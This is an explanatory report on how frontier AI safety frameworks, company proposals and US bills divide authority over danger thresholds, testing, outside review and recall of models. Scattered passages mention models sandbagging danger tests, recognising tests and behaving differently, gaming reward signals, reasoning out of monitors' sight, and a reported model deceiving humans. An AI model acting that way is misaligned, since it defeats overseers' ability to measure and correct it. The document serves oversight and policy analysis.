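# How frontier AI companies' safety frameworks divide power: who writes the tests, who grades them, and who can block or recall a model

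## What AI companies publish about safety, and the decisions it covers

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company sets out how it will test its highly capable AI models for catastrophic risks, and what it will do when a test goes badly. These risks include help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems acting outside their developers' control. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the subject. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for how governments should regulate the most powerful models. These frameworks, laws and plans all assign authority over the tests, the grades, the release of a model and the penalty for a broken promise.

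A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and they usually base it on the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the rules the company wants, which would apply only above 10²⁵ operations and only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Hassabis would instead use scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Computing power is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do. Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but someone has to choose the benchmarks.

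### Safety frameworks

The most commonly discussed frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes the structure that most such documents share. The company identifies a way a model could lead to catastrophe, works out what the model would have to be able to do, and sets that ability as a danger threshold. It then tests its models against the threshold. If a model crosses it, the model needs stronger safeguards, and the company is supposed to hold back if those safeguards are not ready.

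Under OpenAI's rules for biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give meaningful help to a novice (anyone with basic technical training) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. At "Critical", where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that when a model reaches one, the company reviews a detailed argument that the risk is manageable before launching the model externally. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended that review to large-scale internal deployment (use within the company). Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added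 a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels to catch less extreme risks sooner.

All twelve policies that METR compared included deployment safeguards, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment and only eight set conditions for halting development.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such protections. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, introduced published safety goals and risk reports, which periodically assess the severe risks that the company's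 models pose. Anthropic (2026) noted in its change log that version 3.1 clarifies that the company remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. This adds no obligation, since any company is free to pause. Version 3.4, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

OpenAI has revised its safety framework less often. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was still judging new models under the framework in August 2026.

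### From voluntary policies to state law

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of the Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document". In May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR could find twelve published policies. No regulator could act against a company that broke its promise to publish one.

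State legislators tried to change that. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares frontier AI rules, covers their attempts up to June 2026. California's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a less demanding bill by the same state senator, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. The main dispute was over outside testing. Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required developers to hire an independent evaluator, but legislators removed that requirement from the final versions, while Illinois kept it in SB 315.

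CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed while those that mirror existing industry practice became law. California's SB 53 fits this pattern because it made binding a document that companies were already writing. A large developer in the state must write a framework that describes the thresholds it uses, publish the framework and comply with it. The developer still sets those thresholds and decides most of the framework's other content.

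### Compliance documents

The new laws produced a second kind of company document, easy to confuse with a safety framework. In Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy SB 53 and other regulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy would carry on as a voluntary statement of best practice, even where it "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law demands. OpenAI (2026) made a similar split in May with its Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. (Titles are no help here. Microsoft's voluntary safety policy is also called the Frontier Governance Framework.)

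A company can loosen its voluntary policy without changing its compliance document, which is the one a regulator will hold it to. Readers therefore need to check which document contains a given promise.

OpenAI's compliance document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three categories tracked by its voluntary Preparedness Framework (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). In this respect the law, or at least the European code, has led OpenAI to publish a broader account than its own policy gives.

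### The three proposals of 2026

A policy proposal describes what a company thinks governments should require of the whole industry, and it doesn't bind anyone, including the company that wrote it.

The proposals came out during an unusual few months. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House, until then firmly against regulation, briefly considered requiring government review before release, but the order it issued in June made review voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

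OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), announced on 3 June, calls for a national framework built on the state laws, with a stronger CAISI as the main federal safety institution and a wider effort to prepare the country for AI-related threats.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework followed on 10 June. It chiefly calls for government to have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, along with mandatory testing and independent evaluation. In it, Anthropic argues that transparency, which it had supported in the state laws, is no longer enough.

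In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposes a standards body that industry would largely fund and the federal government would oversee. Companies would at first submit models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of entering the US market. Hassabis published the essay on his personal Substack under his own name, and it is not a policy of Google or Google DeepMind.

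Press comparisons sometimes treat a leader's views as the company's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that the three men broadly agreed that outsiders should test models before release, but disagreed over whether government alone should have the final say. For OpenAI's position, it used a Financial Times article by the chief executive, Sam Altman, which proposes an international body, whereas the June blueprint is about American institutions.

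Between June and early November, Anthropic turned its framework into a draft federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note from the law firm Baker Botts. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that this outline would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, so it would cover decisions made well before release.

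### The bills before Congress

Three federal proposals matter most for comparison with the companies' plans. None is law.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on 23 July with Democratic support (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would set national rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with heavier duties for larger developers. The original text would also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subjects. The bill's leading Democrat, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting that part. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep stronger protections, so "the FRONTIER Act" can now mean either the original text or her proposed version. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill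 Switch Bill* (2026) noted that no new bill text had appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act, which is aimed at oversight of the most advanced AI development (news release, Targeted News Service).

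House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act (the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act). The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks, set civil penalties, create an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and leave states free to go further. The sponsors released the text on 2 December, but only as a discussion draft.

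Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, early December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. The accord that the heads of the leading companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary.

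### The chain of decisions

Despite their differences, every framework, proposal and bill covers the same series of decisions: who defines the tests, who runs and grades them, who decides whether to release the model, who can stop or withdraw it later, and who punishes a breach of the rules. In the simplest arrangement, the company does all of this, as in the example of an imaginary model called Heron.

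Long before Heron exists, the company's safety staff define a danger threshold, which a model crosses if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. They choose tests to serve as a proxy for that ability, perhaps a set of questions about laboratory procedure and a trial in which students plan an experiment with and without the model. They also set the score that counts as crossing the threshold, and no outsider has to approve any of these decisions.

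After Heron finishes training, the company that trained it also runs the tests. The testers' effort matters because a model can seem less capable than it is if nobody prompts it well. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, though it thought the resulting risk was low. Suppose Heron's results fall just under the threshold, and the company's experts disagree about what that means. An internal committee settles on "below threshold". Real cases are often this unclear. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

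At this point, an outside evaluator could test the model or judge the company's assessment of its risks. A compliance audit is different because it checks only whether the company followed its framework. Heron could pass such an audit and still be dangerous if the framework was weak.

Next, the executives decide whether to release Heron. They know the committee's grade and perhaps a rival's launch date. No government or other outside body tests the model before the public can use it (pre-release review) or has the legal authority to forbid its release (blocking power). By the time Heron goes on sale, the company's own engineers may have been using it for weeks.

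Companies sometimes grade their own models against their own interest. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. This is good evidence that self-assessment can produce unwelcome answers, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because the public learns of such answers only when a company chooses to publish them.

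Two months after launch, Heron's users find a way around its safeguards. The company can repair the safeguards, limit who has access, or take the model down and lose the revenue. A recall here means an order to withdraw, suspend or restrict a model already in use, and no one in this arrangement has the authority to give that order.

Finally, an employee may discover that the company never ran a test its framework requires. The company investigates itself and decides whether to tell the public and what to do next. In California, skipping the test could now break state law if the company promised it in its compliance document. Under a purely voluntary policy, the outcome depends on the integrity of the company's leaders. Anthropic's review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy is a fairly good example of self-reporting. The company disclosed that it had finished a round of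 evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, explained that the extra days had allowed better testing, and changed the deadline to six months.

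## Who writes the tests and sets the danger thresholds

Heron's maker set its own danger threshold and tests, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do much the same. Their thresholds are mostly sentences describing a dangerous ability. Before anyone can score a model against such a description, someone has to turn it into questions, trials and a number, and whoever does that has a lot of influence over which models count as dangerous.

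### How the companies set their own thresholds

Google's staff define a Critical Capability Level by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the smallest set of abilities it would need for one of them. The resulting levels are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the help a model provides beyond what the same people could manage without generative AI, and Google develops the reference scenarios itself. The Tracked Capability Level for these weapons has similar wording but covers attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm".

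Google also sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. It may base them on test results, expert opinion or other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates further, and if it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, it may move the threshold. This can be sensible when a threshold gives warnings too early, but it means the same company sets the threshold, judges whether a warning was false and decides whether to move it. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In its review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the continued reliance on the company's internal judgment.

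According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's top cybersecurity threshold, Critical, if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Although the threshold is public, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, noted that the framework gives no details of the capability tests.

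In August, OpenAI made a preliminary finding that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. Help Net Security reported that the company tightened security while it continued testing. OpenAI had handled biology the same way in 2025. In both cases it chose to act when it could not rule out a threshold, which is much stricter than waiting for proof.

The company can also change the threshold. Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. Much of the document dated from 2023, so OpenAI had good reasons to revise it. Still, a company that rewrites a threshold just as its models reach it is asking for a lot of trust. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, described internal reviews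 at each stage of development, overseen by the company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, both of which are part of OpenAI's own structure.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to being numerical. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, so that two years of normal progress happen in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, effective scale grows ninefold (3 × 3), and a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). Anthropic still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and how much of the speed-up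 is due to automation.

Anthropic has adjusted these definitions twice this year. In April it clarified that the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, since doubling the research work need not double the progress. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

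### Three proposals for sharing the job

OpenAI would give government a large part in writing the tests. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the full text of its June blueprint, proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. It details joint development of the methods for only one subject, recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. There, CAISI would develop methods and benchmarks with developers, academics, national security agencies and other countries. Developers would supply their own measurements, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically check them using CAISI's methods.

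Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a law that names four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Each developer would test its own models for these risks and publish a summary of the results. An outside evaluator would then examine the models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk.

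The government agency would have little say over the danger threshold. Under one of the optional safeguards Anthropic proposes, the agency could seek penalties only if there were a procedural failure, or if the developer or the evaluator found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not seek them based on its own view of the risk. The developer and the evaluator would therefore decide how much risk is "significant". An evaluator could object to a weak test, but only after the company had chosen it.

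Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved towards outside testing. On 30 November he proposed that public agencies or licensed third parties test the models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to eventually take over test writing from the companies. It would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and write the tests that such a model has to pass. At first it would develop the tests in consultation with the labs. Later, Hassabis wants it to build up enough expertise to write held-out tests, which the labs would not see in advance. It would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter to begin with, and replace any that had become too easy or out of date.

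Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If that body writes the tests, the industry might still control them, though no single company would.

### Does the benchmark matter more than the law?

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, argues that whoever defines the benchmark for a risk defines what counts as dangerous. A law might require every company to evaluate its models for severe risks, without favouring anyone, but it has no practical effect until someone decides how to measure those risks. If companies write the benchmarks, Khan concludes, the neutral statute becomes "in effect, an industry regime". Influence over benchmarks may also last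 longer than influence over the statute. Congress might pass a law once in a decade, while a technical body revises its standards continually, usually with the best-informed companies taking part.

Whoever writes the tests and sets the thresholds has a lot of room for judgment. Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. To test a model called Heron, testers ask 200 students to plan a harmless experiment that resembles one step of the work. Of the 100 students who use Heron, 32 produce a workable plan, compared with 20 of the 100 who work without it.

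The company has decided that help is "meaningful" when it doubles the number of novices who succeed. That would take 40 students, so Heron passes with a score of 32. An outside body reads the same law and reasons that every extra capable novice is a potential attacker, so it allows a gain of no more than ten students in a hundred. That puts the limit at 30, and Heron fails. Both sides accept the score, and neither has cheated.

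Agreeing on a limit of 40 wouldn't settle it either. With groups this small, chance could account for a good part of the result. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 24 students in a hundred, so a real doubling, which needs a gain of 20, is still possible. Heron can go on sale if the rule lets a company release a model until a test shows it to be dangerous, but not if the test has to rule the danger out, as OpenAI required of itself with Astra. Whoever writes the benchmark also needs to decide which rule applies, and a law that specifies only "meaningful help" leaves that open.

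The standard reply is that the people who know how to write good tests work inside the labs. Khan accepts much of this. A serious evaluation needs access to the model, up-to-date methods and scarce talent, and the government is short of all three. It could acquire them, but only by hiring from the labs, which creates conflicts of interest. Khan would therefore let industry contribute, provided that the public body publishes its methods, has independent experts validate them, and keeps the final say over what they contain. Without those conditions, the government would be lending its authority to industry preferences, which Khan considers worse than having a weaker body that claims no such authority.

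The reply is much stronger on how to test models than on where to set the danger thresholds. An OpenAI biologist may well know better than any official how to find out what a model can do, but working at a lab doesn't give anyone special authority on how many additional capable novices the public should accept.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities to emerge as models improve, but the company does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

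Congress could pass a law long before anyone has written the tests it depends on, because there is still no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

### Secret tests and published rules

Hassabis wants held-out tests to prevent overfitting, where a model does well on particular questions without having the general ability they are supposed to measure. On danger tests, the company would like a low score. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail or refuse them while leaving the underlying ability more or less intact.

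Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. A reader raised this case in a comment on *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, a Substack post by the AI critic Marcus. The reader argued that developers who know the protocol in advance will train their models to detect the test and behave accordingly, so the tests have to be opaque and keep changing. But other people will see such tests as unaccountable. Marcus welcomed the Hassabis plan but wants the testing to be transparent as well as independent. Keeping the questions secret is also only a partial defence, since a model may recognise that it is being tested without having seen the questions before.

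The case for publishing the tests gets stronger as the consequences of failing them get heavier. Under the later stage of the Hassabis plan, a model that fails could not enter the US market. Its developer would want to know whether the test was any good, whether the graders made a mistake, and whether a competitor had an easier test, and would find it hard to contest the result without this information. Khan notes that when a US agency changes binding requirements, the Administrative Procedure Act generally obliges it to give notice, take public comments and explain its reasons. That would be hard to do with secret tests that change every quarter. Hassabis proposes a public-private body, so it isn't clear how far the Act would apply to it.

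A standards body could resolve much of this conflict by publishing its rules and keeping only the current test questions secret, just as a school exam has a public syllabus and pass mark but a secret paper. It would publish the ability it is testing for, the score that counts as failing and its allowance for error, and invite comment on changes to any of these. When it retired a set of questions, it could release them so that companies and researchers could check whether the test had been fair.

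This would work better for some risks than for others. Old questions about software bugs are fairly safe to publish, but those about making a pathogen may not be. For the latter, a developer would probably need to appeal confidentially to reviewers who could see the test.

### Could one number do the job?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone goes past each limit. The limits would be based on other evaluations and on perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ" and which would not need a new set of questions every few months. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models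 are doing.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability before each one. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, a kind of average probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, 4, which means the model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely options each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

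OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also known as the loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki gave losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to less than 2.3. This small drop accompanied large gains in what models can do. Fluent conversation arrived at a loss of about 0.99, and major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8.

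Pachocki's main argument is that ordinary benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. Most tests that suited GPT-2 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, whereas perplexity has stayed informative. Perplexity also requires no guess about which dangerous ability will appear next, an advantage over a test like Heron's, which can find only the danger its designers thought of.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as writing working code, and this can make it far more capable without changing the pretraining loss. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that Anthropic uses internally to track overall capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI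 限速”倡议* reported the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's graph also supports Kaplan. Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

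Kaplan also thinks companies would game the measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. A cap on pretraining would give developers a reason to stop just short of it and put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. The cap could therefore encourage one of the behaviours it is meant to prevent.

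Companies' perplexity figures would be hard to compare even if everyone were honest, because perplexity is an average per token and developers divide text into tokens differently. The model in the example above gave the text a total probability of 1/64. Divided into three tokens, the text has a perplexity of 4. If another company's model gives the same text the same total probability but divides it into six tokens, the perplexity is 2, although neither model predicts the text any better. A common standard would have to correct for this difference and use the same text for every company. OpenAI's figures come from a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and outsiders can't check them.

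Pachocki had already admitted several of these weaknesses. Mint's *Explained* quotes his list, which includes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from reasoning. OpenAI also proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's figures therefore rule out perplexity as the only limit, which OpenAI did not propose, but they are a much weaker argument against using it as an early warning. Kaplan also conceded that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, where it may not appear in the written reasoning that monitors read.

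Lawmakers usually base thresholds on computing power, which has a similar problem. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold at that level would have missed them.

Kaplan would rather combine benchmarks that test the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies and have developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. This package would be harder to game than one number, but someone would still have to write each test and set its passing score. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit in OpenAI's plan should be or who would check that companies were respecting it.

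## What outside evaluators may see, judge and publish

"Independent evaluation" can mean testing a model, auditing whether the company followed its safety framework, or judging whether the company is right about the risk. How much Kaplan's proposed auditors could achieve inside the companies would depend on which of these they did.

Suppose the company behind Heron brings in an outside tester, auditor and risk reviewer. The tester repeats the biology trial with new students, perhaps people who are better at prompting. The auditor asks for records showing that the company ran the trial its framework promises and that the right committee approved the grade. The risk reviewer reads the company's case for releasing Heron and asks whether a score just under the threshold supports release. Even if the auditor found no breach and the tester got the same score as the company, the reviewer could reject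 the company's conclusion, for example because the trial covered only one step of making a weapon.

### Which job each plan asks for

Under OpenAI's June blueprint, a large developer would hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with safety requirements, including its internal controls and how it has put its framework into practice. Different organisations, certified by CAISI, would periodically conduct technical assessments of the most capable developers. The early priorities for these assessments would include progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful models used internally, security, and how well the safeguards work.

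The technical assessments would reveal much more about danger than the audit would, but the assessors would report to CAISI, and OpenAI proposes no duty to publish their findings. Developers would, however, have to disclose the findings of CAISI's own pre-release tests. The public could therefore learn less from outsiders about the models a company uses internally than about the ones it sells.

Anthropic's June framework focuses on having an outside evaluator judge a company's risk assessment in a published review. No outsider would audit compliance. Instead, Anthropic proposes that each company certify every year that it has followed its safety framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. OpenAI's plan includes an annual outside audit of compliance but lacks a published outside review of the company's reasoning.

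Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). These evaluators could in principle do any of the three jobs. They could also notice problems while a model is still in development, before there is a finished report to review.

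### The rights in Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's list of evaluator rights is the most detailed in any of the companies' plans. The evaluator would get unredacted copies of the company's latest risk report and system cards (the documents that describe a model's abilities and test results at launch), along with access to its most capable models. It could ask relevant questions about the models, the safeguards and the likelihood of catastrophe, and the company would have to give "reasonable responses".

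The evaluator would then publish a review covering whether the risk report contains enough information, how rigorous its reasoning is, and whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claims, especially the overall level of risk in each category. The review would also cover whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and whether they matter. This is particularly useful because an ordinary reader can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the weakest step in the argument.

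The evaluator could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise, it would generally be free to publish, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review.

Anthropic would not give evaluators a general right to inspect logs, internal documents or training records, or to interview staff in private. Suppose Heron's risk report states that employees reviewed every session the monitoring system flagged and found nothing serious. The evaluator could ask how they decided what was serious, but it would have no right to open the sessions. A company can also answer every question truthfully and still leave out an incident that nobody asked about. Anthropic would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements, but someone would first have to discover them.

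"Access" to the models is also vague. It could mean an ordinary chat window, or a version without safeguards plus the model's private reasoning. Anthropic clearly expects some outsiders to receive versions with weaker safeguards, since it would require them to keep such access secure, but it doesn't entitle the evaluator to one. The review also wouldn't have to come before a launch. Companies would publish risk reports every six months, and the evaluator would review the most recent one.

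If the evaluator did not have enough time or access for "a high-integrity evaluation", the government agency could treat that as a violation and seek a fine or a ban on further releases. This might give some leverage to an evaluator who could not see the logs. But the agency would have to decide how much access was enough after the company had refused it, and explicitly listing a right to see the logs would avoid much of that dispute.

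### METR's review of the August risk report

METR has done this kind of review voluntarily for more than a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it also used its own measurements of the model's abilities, so in practice the jobs of tester and risk reviewer overlap.

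In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original in May, to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A published disagreement can apparently lead a company to revise its case even when the reviewer has no legal power.

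The next report came out on 14 August and covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", as ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reported. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from less pervasive kinds.

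*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's response of 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

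METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was "low", but the reasons matter more than the rating. If the risk is low because the safeguards are strong, a more capable model might be acceptable under the same safeguards. If it is low because the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating becomes less reliable with each improvement. A regulator who saw only the shared rating wouldn't know which reason applied.

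Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's June framework proposes that readers of the public report should be able to reach much the same overall conclusion as someone with all the company's information. The August report may have met that standard for the overall rating, but it gave readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

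METR could tell the public which conclusion the hidden examples supported without revealing them. It could not check for incidents missing from the internal report, because it had only that report.

### More access, more redactions

On 5 November METR published two assessments based on a much deeper look inside Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

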